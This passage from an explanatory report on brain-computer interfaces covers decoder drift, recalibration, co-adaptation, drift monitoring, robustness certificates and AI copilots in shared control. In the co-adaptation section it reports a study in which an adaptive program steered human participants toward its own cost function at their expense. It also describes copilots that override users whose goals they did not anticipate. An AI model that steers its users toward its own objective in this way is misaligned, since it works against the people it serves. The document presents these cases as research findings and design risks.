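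Some of the change is physical. *Test-Time Adaptation of Spiking Neural Networks for Intracortical Neural Decoding* (2026) describes how tiny movements of an implant bring different neurons within range of its electrodes, and how the brain's supporting cells slowly grow around the contacts. An EEG cap sits in a slightly different place each time it is worn. Zhang and colleagues add that attention, fatigue and eye movements alter EEG. Medication can also alter it; benzodiazepines, for example, strengthen its fast rhythms.

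Users also change what they do. Casey Harrell switched from voiced to silent speech. He also stopped imagining a hand on a mouse and began moving the cursor by what he called intuition.

Software changes can look like drift even when the brain signals stay the same. On day 467 after Harrell's surgery, engineers changed the cursor's speed settings, which helped him stop on small buttons. Card and colleagues report that his scores in the daily calibration task did not show the improvement because its targets were too large to require precision. An update that made his control worse could have gone unnoticed for the same reason.

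Researchers can separate these causes. Vansteensel, Leinders and colleagues (2024), in *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, followed a woman with ALS who produced clicks by attempting to move her right hand. Her control failed after about six years. Attempted movement no longer produced a reliable response, but stroking her hand with a brush still produced one at the same electrodes, so the hardware was probably working. Brain scans eight years apart showed severe loss of tissue. The likely cause was her disease, which recalibration could not have reversed.

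Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, measured drift in 73 sessions over five years with a paralysed man known as T5, who has 192 electrodes in his motor cortex. They distinguished two kinds of change:

- In a baseline shift, a neuron fires more or less than before but still responds to the same directions of movement. The cursor gets a constant push to one side, and subtracting the new average removes most of it.
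- In a tuning change, neurons respond to different directions than before. Correcting the averages doesn't help, and the decoder needs new weights.

Baselines can shift within minutes, while tuning usually changes over days. When the decoder was one to two weeks old, the median push was 79% as strong as T5's maximum effort, enough to make control almost impossible without correction.

### A rotation of one degree a day

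Suppose the mapping from brain signal to cursor direction rotates by one degree a day while the decoder stays fixed. After d days, each unit of intended movement produces:

forward motion = cos(d°), sideways error = sin(d°)

After 30 days, the decoder moves the cursor at 30° to the intended direction. If the user tries to move the cursor 10 centimetres forward to a button, it ends up 8.7 centimetres forward (cos 30° = 87 per cent of the intended distance) and 5 centimetres to the side (sin 30° = 50 per cent). On day 90 the cursor moves only sideways, and after that, trying to move it towards a button moves it away.

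Users watch the cursor and correct its direction as it moves, so it follows a curve that still reaches the button. The curve is 1/cos(d°) times as long as a straight line, which makes it 15 per cent longer after 30 days and twice as long after 60. A log that records only whether the user reached the target would show nothing wrong for weeks.

In real drift, neurons change in different ways, so the decoded movement becomes weaker and noisier as well as rotated. Drift can also partly reverse. In a month-long test, participant T5 took 6.8 seconds per target with a fixed decoder on day 14 but only 3.6 seconds on day 28.

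### Four ways to recalibrate

In supervised recalibration, the computer shows a target and the user tries to reach it. The software pairs the brain activity with the known direction and refits the decoder to reduce the error. In the rotation example, a few minutes of this would reveal the 30-degree error and remove it. These labels are the most reliable available, but the user has to stop whatever they were doing and often needs a technician's help. Harrell spent an average of 16.9 minutes a day calibrating his cursor. A recurrent network trained on up to 44 earlier sessions cut this to 9.2 minutes, which he still needed for the click decoder and for updating the signal averages.

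A decoder can also learn during ordinary use by taking its own guesses about the user's target as training labels. Retrospective target inference labels the brain activity before a click with the direction of the clicked item, on the assumption that the user was heading there. Wilson and colleagues' method, PRI-T, also uses the cursor's path. It divides the screen into a grid, estimates from the path how likely each square is to be the target, and gives uncertain estimates less weight when refitting the decoder. It can therefore learn while the user hovers over a menu without clicking.

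Alignment needs no labels, but it assumes that the overall shape of the brain activity persists even as individual neurons change. The software reduces each day's recording to a few shared patterns, rotates the new patterns until they best match those of a reference day, and feeds the result to the old decoder. Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues (2024), in *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable*, aligned recordings over 1,106 days in one person and 871 in another, and found lasting structure. However, both people imagined the same set of movements each time, and someone browsing the web doesn't produce such closely matched recordings.

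Wilson and colleagues compared these methods in simulations of two months' use. On day 60, a decoder fitted on day 0 took 9.6 seconds per target, compared with 1.5 seconds with supervised recalibration. Every unsupervised method failed when it had to adapt to 60 days of change at once. With daily updates, PRI-T took 1.5 seconds and retrospective inference 1.8, while alignment took about twice as long as supervised recalibration and left some sessions uncontrollable. The researchers then tested PRI-T with T5 for 28 days without supervised retraining after the first day. It consistently beat both a fixed decoder and alignment, but the test covered only one man and one task, moving a cursor to targets.

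The fourth approach starts from a model trained on many users, in the hope that their data covers much of the variation a new user will produce. In *EDAPT*, Haxel, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) trained such a model and then kept adjusting it to each person. Accuracy improved across nine datasets, and each update took less than 200 milliseconds on consumer hardware. The adjustments were supervised, so the system still needed a source of correct answers.

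*When Should Deployed BCI Decoders Adapt?* (2026) gives a reason to distrust results from artificial drift. Its adaptive EEG system restored accuracy after the researchers deliberately mixed up the channels. But when the signals of nine people changed naturally between sessions, the fixed decoder still averaged 73.5 per cent on one test and 76.1 per cent on another, and adapting no longer improved average accuracy. Adapting would have helped some people, but the system couldn't identify them in advance.

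### How a decoder can confirm its own errors

Suppose a decoder has two commands, "yes" and "no", and drift has made 30 of every 100 attempts at "no" look like "yes". If the system treats its output as correct, it labels those 30 recordings "yes" and refits the decoder to them. The new decoder may then score 100 per cent when tested against those labels, while still misreading 30 of every 100 attempts at "no".

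A language prior can make this worse. If the decoder in the pills example trained on its own wrong output, it would learn from a recording of "can't" labeled as "can", and would then need even clearer neural evidence to decode the next "can't" correctly.

Self-labelling works for a cursor because the user keeps correcting stray movements, so the path ends near the true target. Wilson and colleagues suggest that this is why PRI-T could repair badly outdated decoders in their simulations but not on stored recordings, where nobody could respond to the errors. The method therefore works only if the user still has enough control to reach the target. It would also fail if an AI agent finished the movement and the decoder then trained on the agent's choice.

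Alignment has no such correction, so its errors accumulate. If each daily rotation adds a random error of about 3 degrees, the typical error after 60 rotations is 3 × √60 ≈ 23 degrees. In one simulation, Wilson and colleagues let the misalignment grow to at least 70 degrees before trying to repair it. More data at best stopped alignment from adding further errors, whereas both self-labelling methods reduced the error to far below its starting point.

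Harrell's speech system instead asks him to confirm whether it decoded each sentence correctly. It trains only on confirmed sentences and prompted ones, and it holds back about a third of new sentences as a test. It keeps an update only if performance on the held-back sentences improves. Harrell estimated that he pressed the wrong rating less than 1 per cent of the time. This is much safer than trusting the decoder's output, but apart from the prompted sentences, the test includes only sentences that the decoder got right. An update could therefore make the decoder worse at rare names or unusual requests and still pass.

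### When user and decoder both adapt

Suppose the cursor goes 10 degrees too far to the right. The user aims 10 degrees further left, and at the same moment the decoder rotates its output 10 degrees to the left. The cursor now goes 10 degrees too far left, and both correct it again. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech BCIs, describes this as user and decoder "chasing" one another. If the user removes a fraction a of the error at each step and the decoder removes a fraction b, then:

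new error = (1 − a − b) × old error

Suppose the user corrects a fraction a of the error at each step and the decoder corrects a fraction b, so the error is multiplied by 1 − a − b. The error shrinks only if a + b lies between 0 and 2. If b = 1.5 and the user doesn't adapt, the decoder overcorrects, but the error still halves in size at each step. If the user also corrects with a = 0.8, the multiplier becomes −1.3 and the error grows by 30 per cent a step. Real learning is less regular than this, but *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* reports the same danger in published models. The review also warns that completely retraining a decoder every day disrupts the user's learning, while occasional adjustment lets skill develop much as it does with a fixed decoder.

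Even a stable mapping may demand unnecessary effort from the user. If the signal has rotated by 30 degrees, the decoder might correct 10 degrees and the user the other 20. The cursor goes straight and the measured error is zero, so no error remains to make either adapt further. But the user has to aim 20 degrees off for every movement. A decoder that corrected all 30 degrees would also have zero measured error, and the user could aim normally.

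Theorists have argued over whether mutual adaptation is worth this trouble. *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Merel, Pianto and colleagues, 2015) showed that, under its assumptions, mutual adaptation cannot beat the best possible fixed decoder combined with ideal learning by the user. *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space* (2016) proved that it can beat a fixed decoder under different, fairly mild assumptions. Some adaptation seems easier to justify for a device used at home, because nobody knows the best decoder in advance and drift would soon make it out of date. *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces* proposes judging co-adaptation by how efficiently the user controls the device, which would count against the 20-degree compromise.

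An adaptive machine can also steer people towards its own objective. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, asked people to use a mouse or touchscreen to make a bar on a display as small as possible. A program whose actions they couldn't see also affected the bar while minimising a different cost function. In one experiment with 20 people, the program tried small changes in how it responded to their movements and adopted whichever lowered its own cost function. Over repeated trials, the outcome moved to the program's optimum, and the participants did worse at their own task. They were still making the best choices available to them, but the program had changed the results of those choices.

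The result depended on how the program learned. In another experiment, it simply adjusted its action to improve its own score, and faster adjustment made the outcome better for the person. Neither experiment involved a BCI, and the researchers had built the conflict of goals into the game. The danger for a BCI is a score that leaves out something the user cares about. For example, a decoder that adapted only for accuracy might have favoured the voiced speech that Harrell gave up because it tired him.

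When a user and a decoder can both adapt, it is hard to tell afterwards which one adapted to the other. Madduri and colleagues studied this with an interface controlled by muscle activity, estimating the user's strategy from how their muscle signals followed the task. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, proved that a user who changes strategy and one who doesn't can produce identical estimates. Changing the decoder changes where the cursor goes, and so changes the situations in which researchers observe the user. Waggoner suggests adding small random changes to the decoder to distinguish the two cases. Anyone who does this on a home device should tell the user, because it means deliberately making control a little worse.

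### Long-term use at home

Few studies have followed people at home for long enough to show how much recalibration a device needs.

| System | Time in use | Accuracy | Recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrell's speech decoder (Card and colleagues) | 19 months at home, more than 3,800 hours | He rated 92 per cent of sentences at least mostly correct | 0 to 20 prompted sentences a day, plus background updates |
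| Harrell's cursor (Card and colleagues) | About 10 months, averaging two hours a day | 2.9 bits per second in a structured test | 16.9 minutes a day, later 9.2 |
| Click decoder for a woman with ALS (Vansteensel and colleagues) | Almost seven years at home | Reliable for about six years, then declining | No daily figure; new electrode combination in December 2021 |

Harrell used his system on 364 of the 397 days after he stopped needing a researcher present. His carers spent about 20 minutes a day setting it up, which is longer than either calibration routine takes. His signals were unusually steady. On three of his four electrode arrays, the similarity between patterns of speech activity stayed above 0.6, where 1 means identical, even between days more than 18 months apart. T5's movement signals showed little similarity after a few months. The studies measured different things in different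 tasks, but the contrast is large enough that one person's recalibration schedule may not suit another.

For more than three years, the woman with ALS could get a carer's attention only with her BCI. In 2020 she began using it at night as well, for example to ask for medication or to have her airway cleared. As her control of the BCI declined, she was also losing the small mouth movements she used to answer questions, and her carers could no longer tell whether a call was intentional. They stopped using the system at night in October 2022 and altogether in March 2023. She had asked the researchers not to log her messages or the accuracy of her home use, so the evidence of decline comes from research visits and from what her family and carers noticed.

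### Detecting drift without knowing the intention

*Non-Stationarity in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) calls the timing of recalibration essential. Recalibrating too often wastes the user's time, and waiting too long leaves them with a failing device. In daily use, though, the software has no record of where the user meant to go, so it can't measure decoding error directly.

Pun, Khoshnevis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings*, devised a method called MINDFUL to get around this. It first stores the range of brain activity from a period of good control. It then takes the most recent 60 seconds of activity, updates this window every second, and computes how far the two distributions differ. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

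D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

Here P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of an activity pattern x in the two periods. The result is 0 if the distributions match. For two bell curves of equal width, it is 0.5 if their centres are one standard deviation apart and 2 if they are two standard deviations apart.

The researchers tested MINDFUL on recordings from two people using fixed decoders. One, T11, had good control for three months, with the cursor typically 27 degrees off course. In later sessions his error averaged 88 degrees, close to the 90 degrees that random movement would give. Over 142 days, the MINDFUL score had a correlation of 0.93 with his error when it combined brain activity with the decoder's output. For the other person, T5, the correlation was 0.72 over 28 days, so the score accounted for only about half of the variation in his error. The score still worked for T11 when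 the reference period came from web browsing.

These are good results for a method that has no information about the user's intentions, but in principle it could miss some drift. In the rotation example, suppose the user moves equally often in every direction. Rotating the mapping changes which activity goes with which direction, but the overall mix of activity stays the same, and so does the score. The correlations suggest that real drift rarely leaves the mix unchanged. The scores reached about 2.75 for T11 but only about 0.9 for T5, so each user needs their own alarm threshold. Pun and colleagues haven't yet established how well the method works with decoders that adapt during use.

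### What a robustness certificate guarantees

A developer might try to prove in advance that small changes in the signal can't do much harm to a decoder's output. In *When Certificates Fail*, Bindra (2026) examined one such proof for EEG decoders. It uses a number L, calculated from the decoder's weights, to guarantee that if the input changes by at most ε, the output scores change by at most L × ε.

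That guarantee limits how far the scores can move, but it doesn't ensure that the decoder still picks the right command. Suppose the right command leads its nearest rival by 2 points and the certificate allows the scores to move by 25. The wrong command could win even though the certificate holds. To rule that out, the lead would have to exceed roughly √2 × L × ε. In Bindra's main tests, no example met that condition at any disturbance size above zero.

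The decoder, EEGNet, chose among four imagined movements and was right 59.4 per cent of the time on undisturbed recordings. Bindra then searched for the most damaging small changes to the input. At ε = 0.25, accuracy fell by 25.7 percentage points to about 34 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The certificate's inequality still held for all nine people, so a limit on how far the scores can move does not show that the device is safe. The guarantee also lapses if the disturbance exceeds ε. Recalibration changes the weights, so the developer would have to calculate L again after each update.

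Bindra's tests with simulated sensor faults are more relevant here, because drift isn't designed to exploit a decoder's weakest point. Strong random noise lowered performance by 30.9 points, and losing channels, at a medium severity setting, lowered it by 24.5. Shifting the signal slightly in time had little effect.

The same framework includes an audit of fidelity, meaning how much of the original signal the model preserves internally. Training a model to reproduce the shape of the EEG wave over time made it preserve the frequencies less well, and training it on frequencies lost the gains in wave shape. A developer therefore has to decide which features matter for the device's purpose. The privacy audit used a model trained to recognise emotions. A simple program used the model's internal representation of a recording to identify which of 15 people it came from. The program was right 48.1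 per cent of the time, compared with 6.7 per cent by chance.

Bindra argues that developers should run all three audits, which seems right because a good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the others. But the study used a different dataset and model for the privacy audit than for the other two, so it doesn't show how robustness, fidelity and privacy trade off within one device. It also used a deliberately loose bound and tested neither implants nor adaptive decoders. A tighter certificate might be more informative, but an assessor should still ask for the stress-test results.

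### What to log, and when to pause, recalibrate or revert

No single measurement identifies the cause of drift, so a monitor should log several together.

| What to log | What a change may mean |
|---|---|
| Average activity and electrical resistance of each electrode, and lost data | A baseline shift or a hardware fault |
| Distance from a reference period, as in MINDFUL | A tuning change, or simply a new activity |
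| Angle error and path length in a short test with known targets | The decoder no longer fits the signal |
| Corrections, cancelled actions and output during rest | Errors in daily use |
| The user's reports of effort, fatigue, medication and changes of strategy | A change in the user |
| Every version of the decoder, language model and settings | A software fault |

Recalibration makes sense when performance has declined gradually and the user can still follow prompts or reliably confirm the output. Retraining the decoder on its own output would be a mistake when corrections are rising sharply, because its labels are least accurate then. If the problem began right after an update, reverting to the previous version is the better first step, so the device should always keep one. A very old version may not help. In the rotation example, going back on day 30 to the decoder from day 0 would restore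 the whole 30-degree error, and a user who had learned to compensate for the newer decoder would also have to unlearn that. A short test of both versions on the same targets would show which one to use, although some software changes may also need a regulator's approval.

The device should pause when a wrong output could do serious harm and neither the user nor the monitor can tell whether the output is reliable. If the device also stimulates the brain, drift may have changed the effect the stimulation is adjusted to produce, so its designers need to give it a safe default setting. But a pause can itself endanger someone who has no other way to call for help. The device should therefore suspend risky functions first, such as sending messages or driving a wheelchair, and keep the call signal running for as long as possible. If carers can no longer tell which calls are intentional, they should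 keep answering every call until they have another reliable way to check on the person.

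## Deciding how much the AI may do on its own

A well-calibrated decoder may still produce a signal too noisy to steer a robotic arm. Many designers therefore use shared control, in which the user's decoded command and an AI's estimate of the goal jointly determine the action. They call this AI a copilot. A copilot that does more leaves the user less to convey through the noisy signal, but its wrong guesses also do more damage.

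### Levels of assistance

| What the AI does | What the user still decides | What a wrong guess causes |
|---|---|---|
| Smooths the cursor's path | Direction and speed throughout | The cursor feels slow to respond |
| Pulls the movement towards a likely target | Direction, against some resistance | The user has to fight the pull |
| Takes over one step, such as a grasp | Where the hand goes | The arm picks up the wrong object |
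| Carries out a whole task | Which task | The whole task goes wrong |
| Plans and acts as a software agent after one decoded command | The request | Several steps go wrong before the user notices |

One device can use several of these levels in turn. In *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface*, Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2020) built an arm whose user first chose an object by looking at it and imagining a movement. The user then steered the arm by gaze, while the robot helped to avoid obstacles. The arm's speed depended on the EEG decoder's confidence that the user was imagining a push. Once the hand was within 5 millimetres of the point above the object, the arm automatically lowered itself and grasped the object.

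A designer can also break a task into steps and require a new signal for each one. *Feasibility and safety of shared EEG/EOG and vision-guided autonomous whole-arm exoskeleton control* describes an exoskeleton that helps its wearer drink. The exoskeleton waits for a signal from the brain or eyes before it reaches, grasps the cup, brings it to the mouth, moves it back or lets go. Seven able-bodied men took an average of 2.1 seconds to start each step, so five steps add about ten seconds to a drink, but a misread signal starts only one step. In Neuralink's VOICE trial, by contrast, Grok works out all the steps from one request.

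### A simple blending rule

The simplest form of shared control is a weighted average:

action = (1 − α) × user command + α × AI command

The weight α ranges from 0, where the AI contributes nothing, to 1, where the user has no direct influence on the movement. If the AI has guessed the goal correctly, a higher α removes more of the decoder's random error. At α = 0.6, for example, only 40 per cent of that error reaches the cursor.

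If the AI guesses wrong, a higher α takes the cursor further off course. Suppose the user wants to move up and the AI predicts a target to the right, with both commands equally strong. The cursor moves 18 degrees away from the intended direction at α = 0.25, 45 degrees at 0.5, and 72 degrees at 0.75. If the AI's target lies in exactly the opposite direction, the cursor stops at α = 0.5. At higher values it moves away from where the user wants to go, even if the user keeps trying to correct it.

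Averaging can also produce a movement that matches neither the user's command nor the AI's. If the user steers left around a glass and the AI steers right, an equal blend sends the arm straight into the glass. Zeng and colleagues adjusted the blend as the arm moved so that the robot helped most with the hardest parts, but they always included the user's command.

### The UCLA copilot study

*Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee et al., 2025) tested copilots for a cursor and a robotic arm at the University of California, Los Angeles. The four participants wore EEG caps. Three had no motor impairment, and the fourth was a man paralysed from the waist down. Two other volunteers, both with spinal cord injuries, left the study after one day because their EEG didn't change enough when they attempted leg movements. The results therefore apply to people whose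 EEG already gives a usable signal.

Participants trained the decoder by repeating prompted actions. For the paralysed man, these were attempts to move his left leg, his right leg or both. A neural network extracted features from the EEG, and a Kalman filter turned them into a cursor velocity by combining each noisy new measurement with a prediction based on earlier ones. The system continued to adapt during use.

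EEG caps also pick up eye movements, and people look at the target they want, so a decoder could appear to read intended movement while following the eyes. To prevent this, the researchers placed prompts such as "left leg" at random positions on the screen during part of the training. When they tried to predict the target's position from the network's features, their accuracy was not reliably above the 12.5 per cent expected by chance.

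The copilots used context and earlier movements, as well as the EEG, to infer the goal, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025). The researchers trained the cursor copilot for 1.2 million steps by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its score by trial and error. For the arm, a camera filmed the table and an object-recognition model located small cubes and crosses, taking about 0.4 seconds each time.

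In the cursor task, participants had 24 seconds to reach each of eight targets around a circle and hold the cursor there for half a second. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that the copilot raised the paralysed man's rate of target hits 3.9-fold and the other participants' rate 2.1-fold on average. In the arm task, participants moved four blocks to four crosses in a set order. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) says that the paralysed man took about six and a half minutes with the copilot and couldn't complete the task without it.

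The paralysed man's success rate in the arm task was 93 per cent, according to the review. He did seven trials with 28 blocks in all, and 26 out of 28 is 93 per cent, so the figure probably counts blocks rather than complete trials. In a simpler test with one block at a time, Lee and colleagues recorded 10 successes in 32 attempts with the copilot and none in 32 without it, so the copilot clearly helped him. The other three participants together succeeded in 63 of 80 attempts with the copilot and 25 of 80 without it. An attempt in this test ended after 40 seconds of movement, or as soon as the participant put the block down anywhere. In the four-block task, participants could pick up a misplaced block and try again, so the man's 93 per cent includes mistakes that he had time to correct.

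Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer, told Science Media Centre Spain that the study had only one patient and no control group, and that its tasks were not designed to simulate daily life. The lack of a control group matters less because each person worked both with and without the copilot. The artificial tasks are a more serious limitation because they restricted in advance which goals a participant could have.

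### When the user wants something unexpected

The UCLA researchers didn't test what happens when a user's goal is not on the copilot's list of goals. They told participants which target to reach, and the arm's copilot looked only for cubes and crosses. The arm automatically picked up or put down a block whenever it came within 2.54 centimetres of a suitable cube or cross. If someone had only wanted to push a block aside or pass over it, the arm would have grasped it.

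Neighbouring blocks were 12 to 14 centimetres apart, which left room between these trigger zones. On a crowded kitchen table, objects less than about 5 centimetres apart would have overlapping zones, and any path between them would set off a grasp. The researchers limited the damage an error could cause by keeping the arm inside a fixed area and making it wait five seconds after each pick or placement.

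The copilot in the study did guess wrong a few times about listed goals. In four of the paralysed man's seven trials, an earlier version of the copilot also used his direction of movement to judge which object he wanted. Twice it failed to put a block down when he had reached a cross, and once it picked up the wrong block. The University of Illinois' *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025) reports that Lee expects more general models to make the copilot better at inferring intent. Such models would probably recognise more goals, but there would also be more goals they could confuse.

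*Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same UCLA laboratory, showed that an always-active copilot can fail badly. It used a copilot design from *To the Noise and Back* (2023), which shifts each user command towards actions found in expert demonstrations. The design depends on the user's goal appearing in those demonstrations. In one simulation, targets could appear anywhere within a robotic arm's reach, and the copilot was not given their locations. A simulated expert hit 18.8 targets a minute alone and none with the copilot.

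McMahan and colleagues proposed that a copilot should intervene only when its action is better than the user's for every possible goal. In the blending rule, α is then always 0 or 1. Suppose a spacecraft could be heading for any of nine landing sites. If the copilot's action is better for eight of them and worse for the ninth, the user stays in control, because the ninth may be the one the user wants. If the user's action would flip the craft over, the copilot's action is better for all nine, and the copilot takes over.

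Eight people used joysticks to play a landing game alone, with an always-active copilot and with a selective one. They landed at the right site in 14 per cent of attempts alone, 68.2 per cent with the always-active copilot and 91.7 per cent with the selective one. The always-active copilot landed them at the wrong site in 14.4 per cent of attempts and kept them in the air until time ran out in another 13.8 per cent. But they crashed in only 3.6 per cent of attempts with it, compared with 8.2 per cent with the selective copilot, so leaving people free to choose was somewhat less safe.

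The selective rule seems the better default for a BCI, but nobody in this experiment used a BCI. The rule needs a reliable estimate of how well each action serves each goal. The researchers got that estimate by training an expert program in a simulator, and a simulator of someone's home would be much harder to build. The rule can also still override a user whose goal is not among those it considers.

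### How sure the system should be before it acts

Let p be the probability that the user wants an action, B the benefit of a right action and H the harm of a wrong one. If doing nothing counts as zero, the expected value of acting is pB − (1 − p)H. The system should act only when this is positive:

pB > (1 − p)H

p(H + B) > H

p > H / (H + B)

If a wrong click is as bad as a right click is good, the system should click when p, the probability that the action is right, is above 0.5. If sending the wrong message is nine times as bad as sending the right one is good, p must exceed 0.9. For a wheelchair near a staircase, where a mistake might be 999 times as bad as a correct move is good, p must exceed 0.999. The threshold for calling for help should be much lower, because a false call sends a carer on a short walk, while a missed one could lead to a death. If a correct call does 99 times as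 much good as a false call does harm, the device should call whenever p exceeds 0.01.

A single threshold for every action would therefore be too risky for some actions and too cautious for others. Zeng and colleagues let the user select an object once the decoder's estimated probability of an imagined movement exceeded 0.6. By the formula, that threshold suits an action whose harm when wrong is 1.5 times its benefit when right. It is reasonable for choosing an object on a table but far too low for sending a message.

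The rule also depends on p being accurate. A decoder that gives a probability of 0.9 should be right nine times out of ten, but signal drift can change how often it is right while it still gives 0.9. The decoder also cannot supply H and B, because those are judgements about the user's life. A misdirected message might embarrass one person and get another fired, so users should have a say in the thresholds for their own devices.

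### False triggers and confirmation

A device that is always on makes most of its decisions when the user wants nothing from it. At one decision a second, it makes 3,600 an hour. If 0.1 per cent of them trigger an action by mistake, the result is:

3,600 × 0.001 = 3.6 unwanted actions an hour

At 3.6 false triggers an hour, a detector that is right 99.9 per cent of the time when the user is idle causes about 58 unwanted actions in a 16-hour day. Limiting these to one a day would require a false-trigger rate below 0.002 per cent. Suppose the user also gives ten real commands an hour and the device detects all of them. Then 10 of its 13.6 actions each hour are wanted, so p, the probability that the user wants a detected command carried out, is only 0.74. That is enough for a click but not for a message that needs 0.9.

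A confirmation step can close the gap. Suppose the device prompts the user to confirm each action and waits for a decoded "yes". It detects a "yes" by mistake 5 per cent of the time and misses a real one 10 per cent of the time. Unwanted actions fall from 3.6 an hour to 0.18, or one every five and a half hours. Nine of the ten real commands go through at the first attempt, and p rises to 0.98. If each confirmation takes three seconds, confirming ten commands takes half a minute an hour. Someone who clicks 600 times an hour would spend half the hour confirming clicks, so the step makes sense only for actions that could do real harm.

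This calculation assumes the two errors are independent, but a loose electrode or a coughing fit could cause both the false command and the false "yes". A confirmation signal from a different part of the body avoids some of this risk. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026), users could cancel a choice by clenching the jaw. The system detected clenches with 96 per cent accuracy, whereas its EEG decoder chose correctly between two imagined movements only 59 per cent of the time.

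Their cancel step has two weaknesses that an assessor should look for in other devices. Clenching made the robot carry out the other available action, so a user who wanted neither could not reject both at that point. The robot also went ahead if the user did nothing, so someone who looks away, falls asleep or can no longer move their jaw would appear to agree. A cancel step is quick and suits actions that are easy to undo, but an action that is hard to undo should wait for a definite "yes".

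### Acting before the user is aware

Some decoders can detect an intention before the person consciously tries to act on it. Nancy Smith, who was paralysed from the neck down in a car crash, had one implant in her motor cortex and another in her posterior parietal cortex, a region involved in planning. When she imagined playing an on-screen keyboard, the system played simple tunes such as "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". She said it felt "like the keys just automatically hit themselves". According to Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?*, the system detected her intention to play hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously attempted to.

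The system had learned from her brain signals as she imagined playing, so it was probably playing notes that she wanted, but she described losing the feeling of pressing the keys. It is unclear from her account whether she could have changed her mind and stopped a note, which matters more for safety. A developer could test this by asking users to prepare a movement and then, on some trials, telling them at the last moment to cancel it. The proportion of cancelled movements that the device still carries out would show how much of their ability to stop users have lost.

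The threshold rule also applies here. Acting earlier makes the device faster, which raises B, but it also lowers p because the person may still decide against the action. A mistaken piano note does so little harm that the added speed is well worth the risk. Before sending a message or moving a wheelchair, the device should wait for the conscious attempt, because avoiding a mistake matters more than saving a few hundred milliseconds.

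Researchers at Synchron have found a related signal in unpublished work. Scientific American reports that the signal appears just before a user selects the wrong option on a screen, and slightly before the user is aware of the mistake. Tom Oxley, the company's chief executive, says that correcting such mistakes automatically would speed things up but mean acting on the user's behalf.

The value of automatic correction depends on how often users make mistakes. Suppose they choose wrongly 5 times in 100, and the detector catches 80 per cent of these errors but also flags 5 per cent of correct choices. In 100 selections it would flag 4 errors and 4.75 correct choices, so automatic correction would spoil more good choices than it repaired. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever mistakes are fairly rare. It would be safer for the system to pause and ask the user, because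 an unnecessary question does much less harm than changing a correct choice.

Matt Angle, the chief executive of Paradromics, describes a "dial" that lets users trade agency for speed. He asks whether people who hand over some control will feel that an action isn't theirs, or will come to feel that they had wanted it all along. The second possibility is more troubling for a safety assessor, because users would stop reporting errors they no longer recognised. Maryam Shanechi, an engineer at the University of Southern California, is more sceptical about how far neural decoding will go, since it can detect only what its training data allow, and those data are hard to obtain.

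### Do users want more control or better results?

The sense of agency is the feeling of being the author of one's own actions. Douglas and colleagues measured it in 30 healthy people, who worked in pairs to fetch food and drink with two robots in a simulated kitchen. In assisted teleoperation, users steered the robot and selected objects with their gaze, and chose actions with EEG. In shared autonomy, the robot drove itself to a place the user selected. In full automation, users chose the food and drink with EEG, and the robot did the rest.

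| | Assisted teleoperation | Shared autonomy | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Average time to finish | 483 seconds | 425 seconds | 151 seconds |
| Average time spent giving commands | 250 seconds | 143 seconds | 17 seconds |

Participants generally preferred full automation, which they rated as the least work and the easiest to use, though some wanted more feedback and a way to intervene. Their sense of positive agency differed slightly across the three levels (p = 0.046), but no two levels differed significantly in direct comparisons. The clearest trend was more agency under shared autonomy than under full automation (p = 0.065). This is weak evidence that automation reduced agency, although Douglas and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found such an effect.

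The difference between 12 and 10 successes is also too small to show that shared autonomy was more reliable. Users chose objects with an eye tracker in shared autonomy but with the unreliable EEG decoder in full automation, so giving full automation a better way to choose objects might have removed the gap.

Zeng and colleagues cite a study in which users wanted more control over a highly autonomous system, even though it performed better than direct BCI control. They also cite reports that people often become frustrated when the system has obviously taken over. Healthy volunteers who can cook for themselves may value convenience in a laboratory kitchen, but someone who depends on a robot for every meal may feel differently about letting it choose the order of events. Because preferences may also change with the task or with how tired a person is, there is good reason to let users adjust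 the level of assistance themselves, with a control they can reach when the AI is doing something they dislike.

Users don't always have to give up control to get better performance. In the joystick experiment by McMahan and colleagues, people who didn't know which mode they were using rated their influence over the spacecraft about as highly with the selective copilot as with no help, and clearly higher than with the always-active one. *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (2021) warns that intervening too often harms the user's experience, so its method penalises the copilot for each intervention during training. McMahan and colleagues object that this discourages useful help as well as needless help. In their simulations with noisy pilots and the same type of network, the penalty method landed successfully 58 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for the selective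 rule, so the timing of help seems to matter more than the amount.

### Connecting a BCI to a language-model agent

A robotic arm's copilot has a short list of possible goals, but a language-model agent can do so many things, such as book a taxi, move money or write to a doctor, that nobody can list them all. *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues for combining BCIs with such agents anyway. In one of its scenarios, a user with severe motor impairment forms a general goal, such as changing something in the room. The agent asks clarifying questions, and the user answers "yes" or "no" through the BCI.

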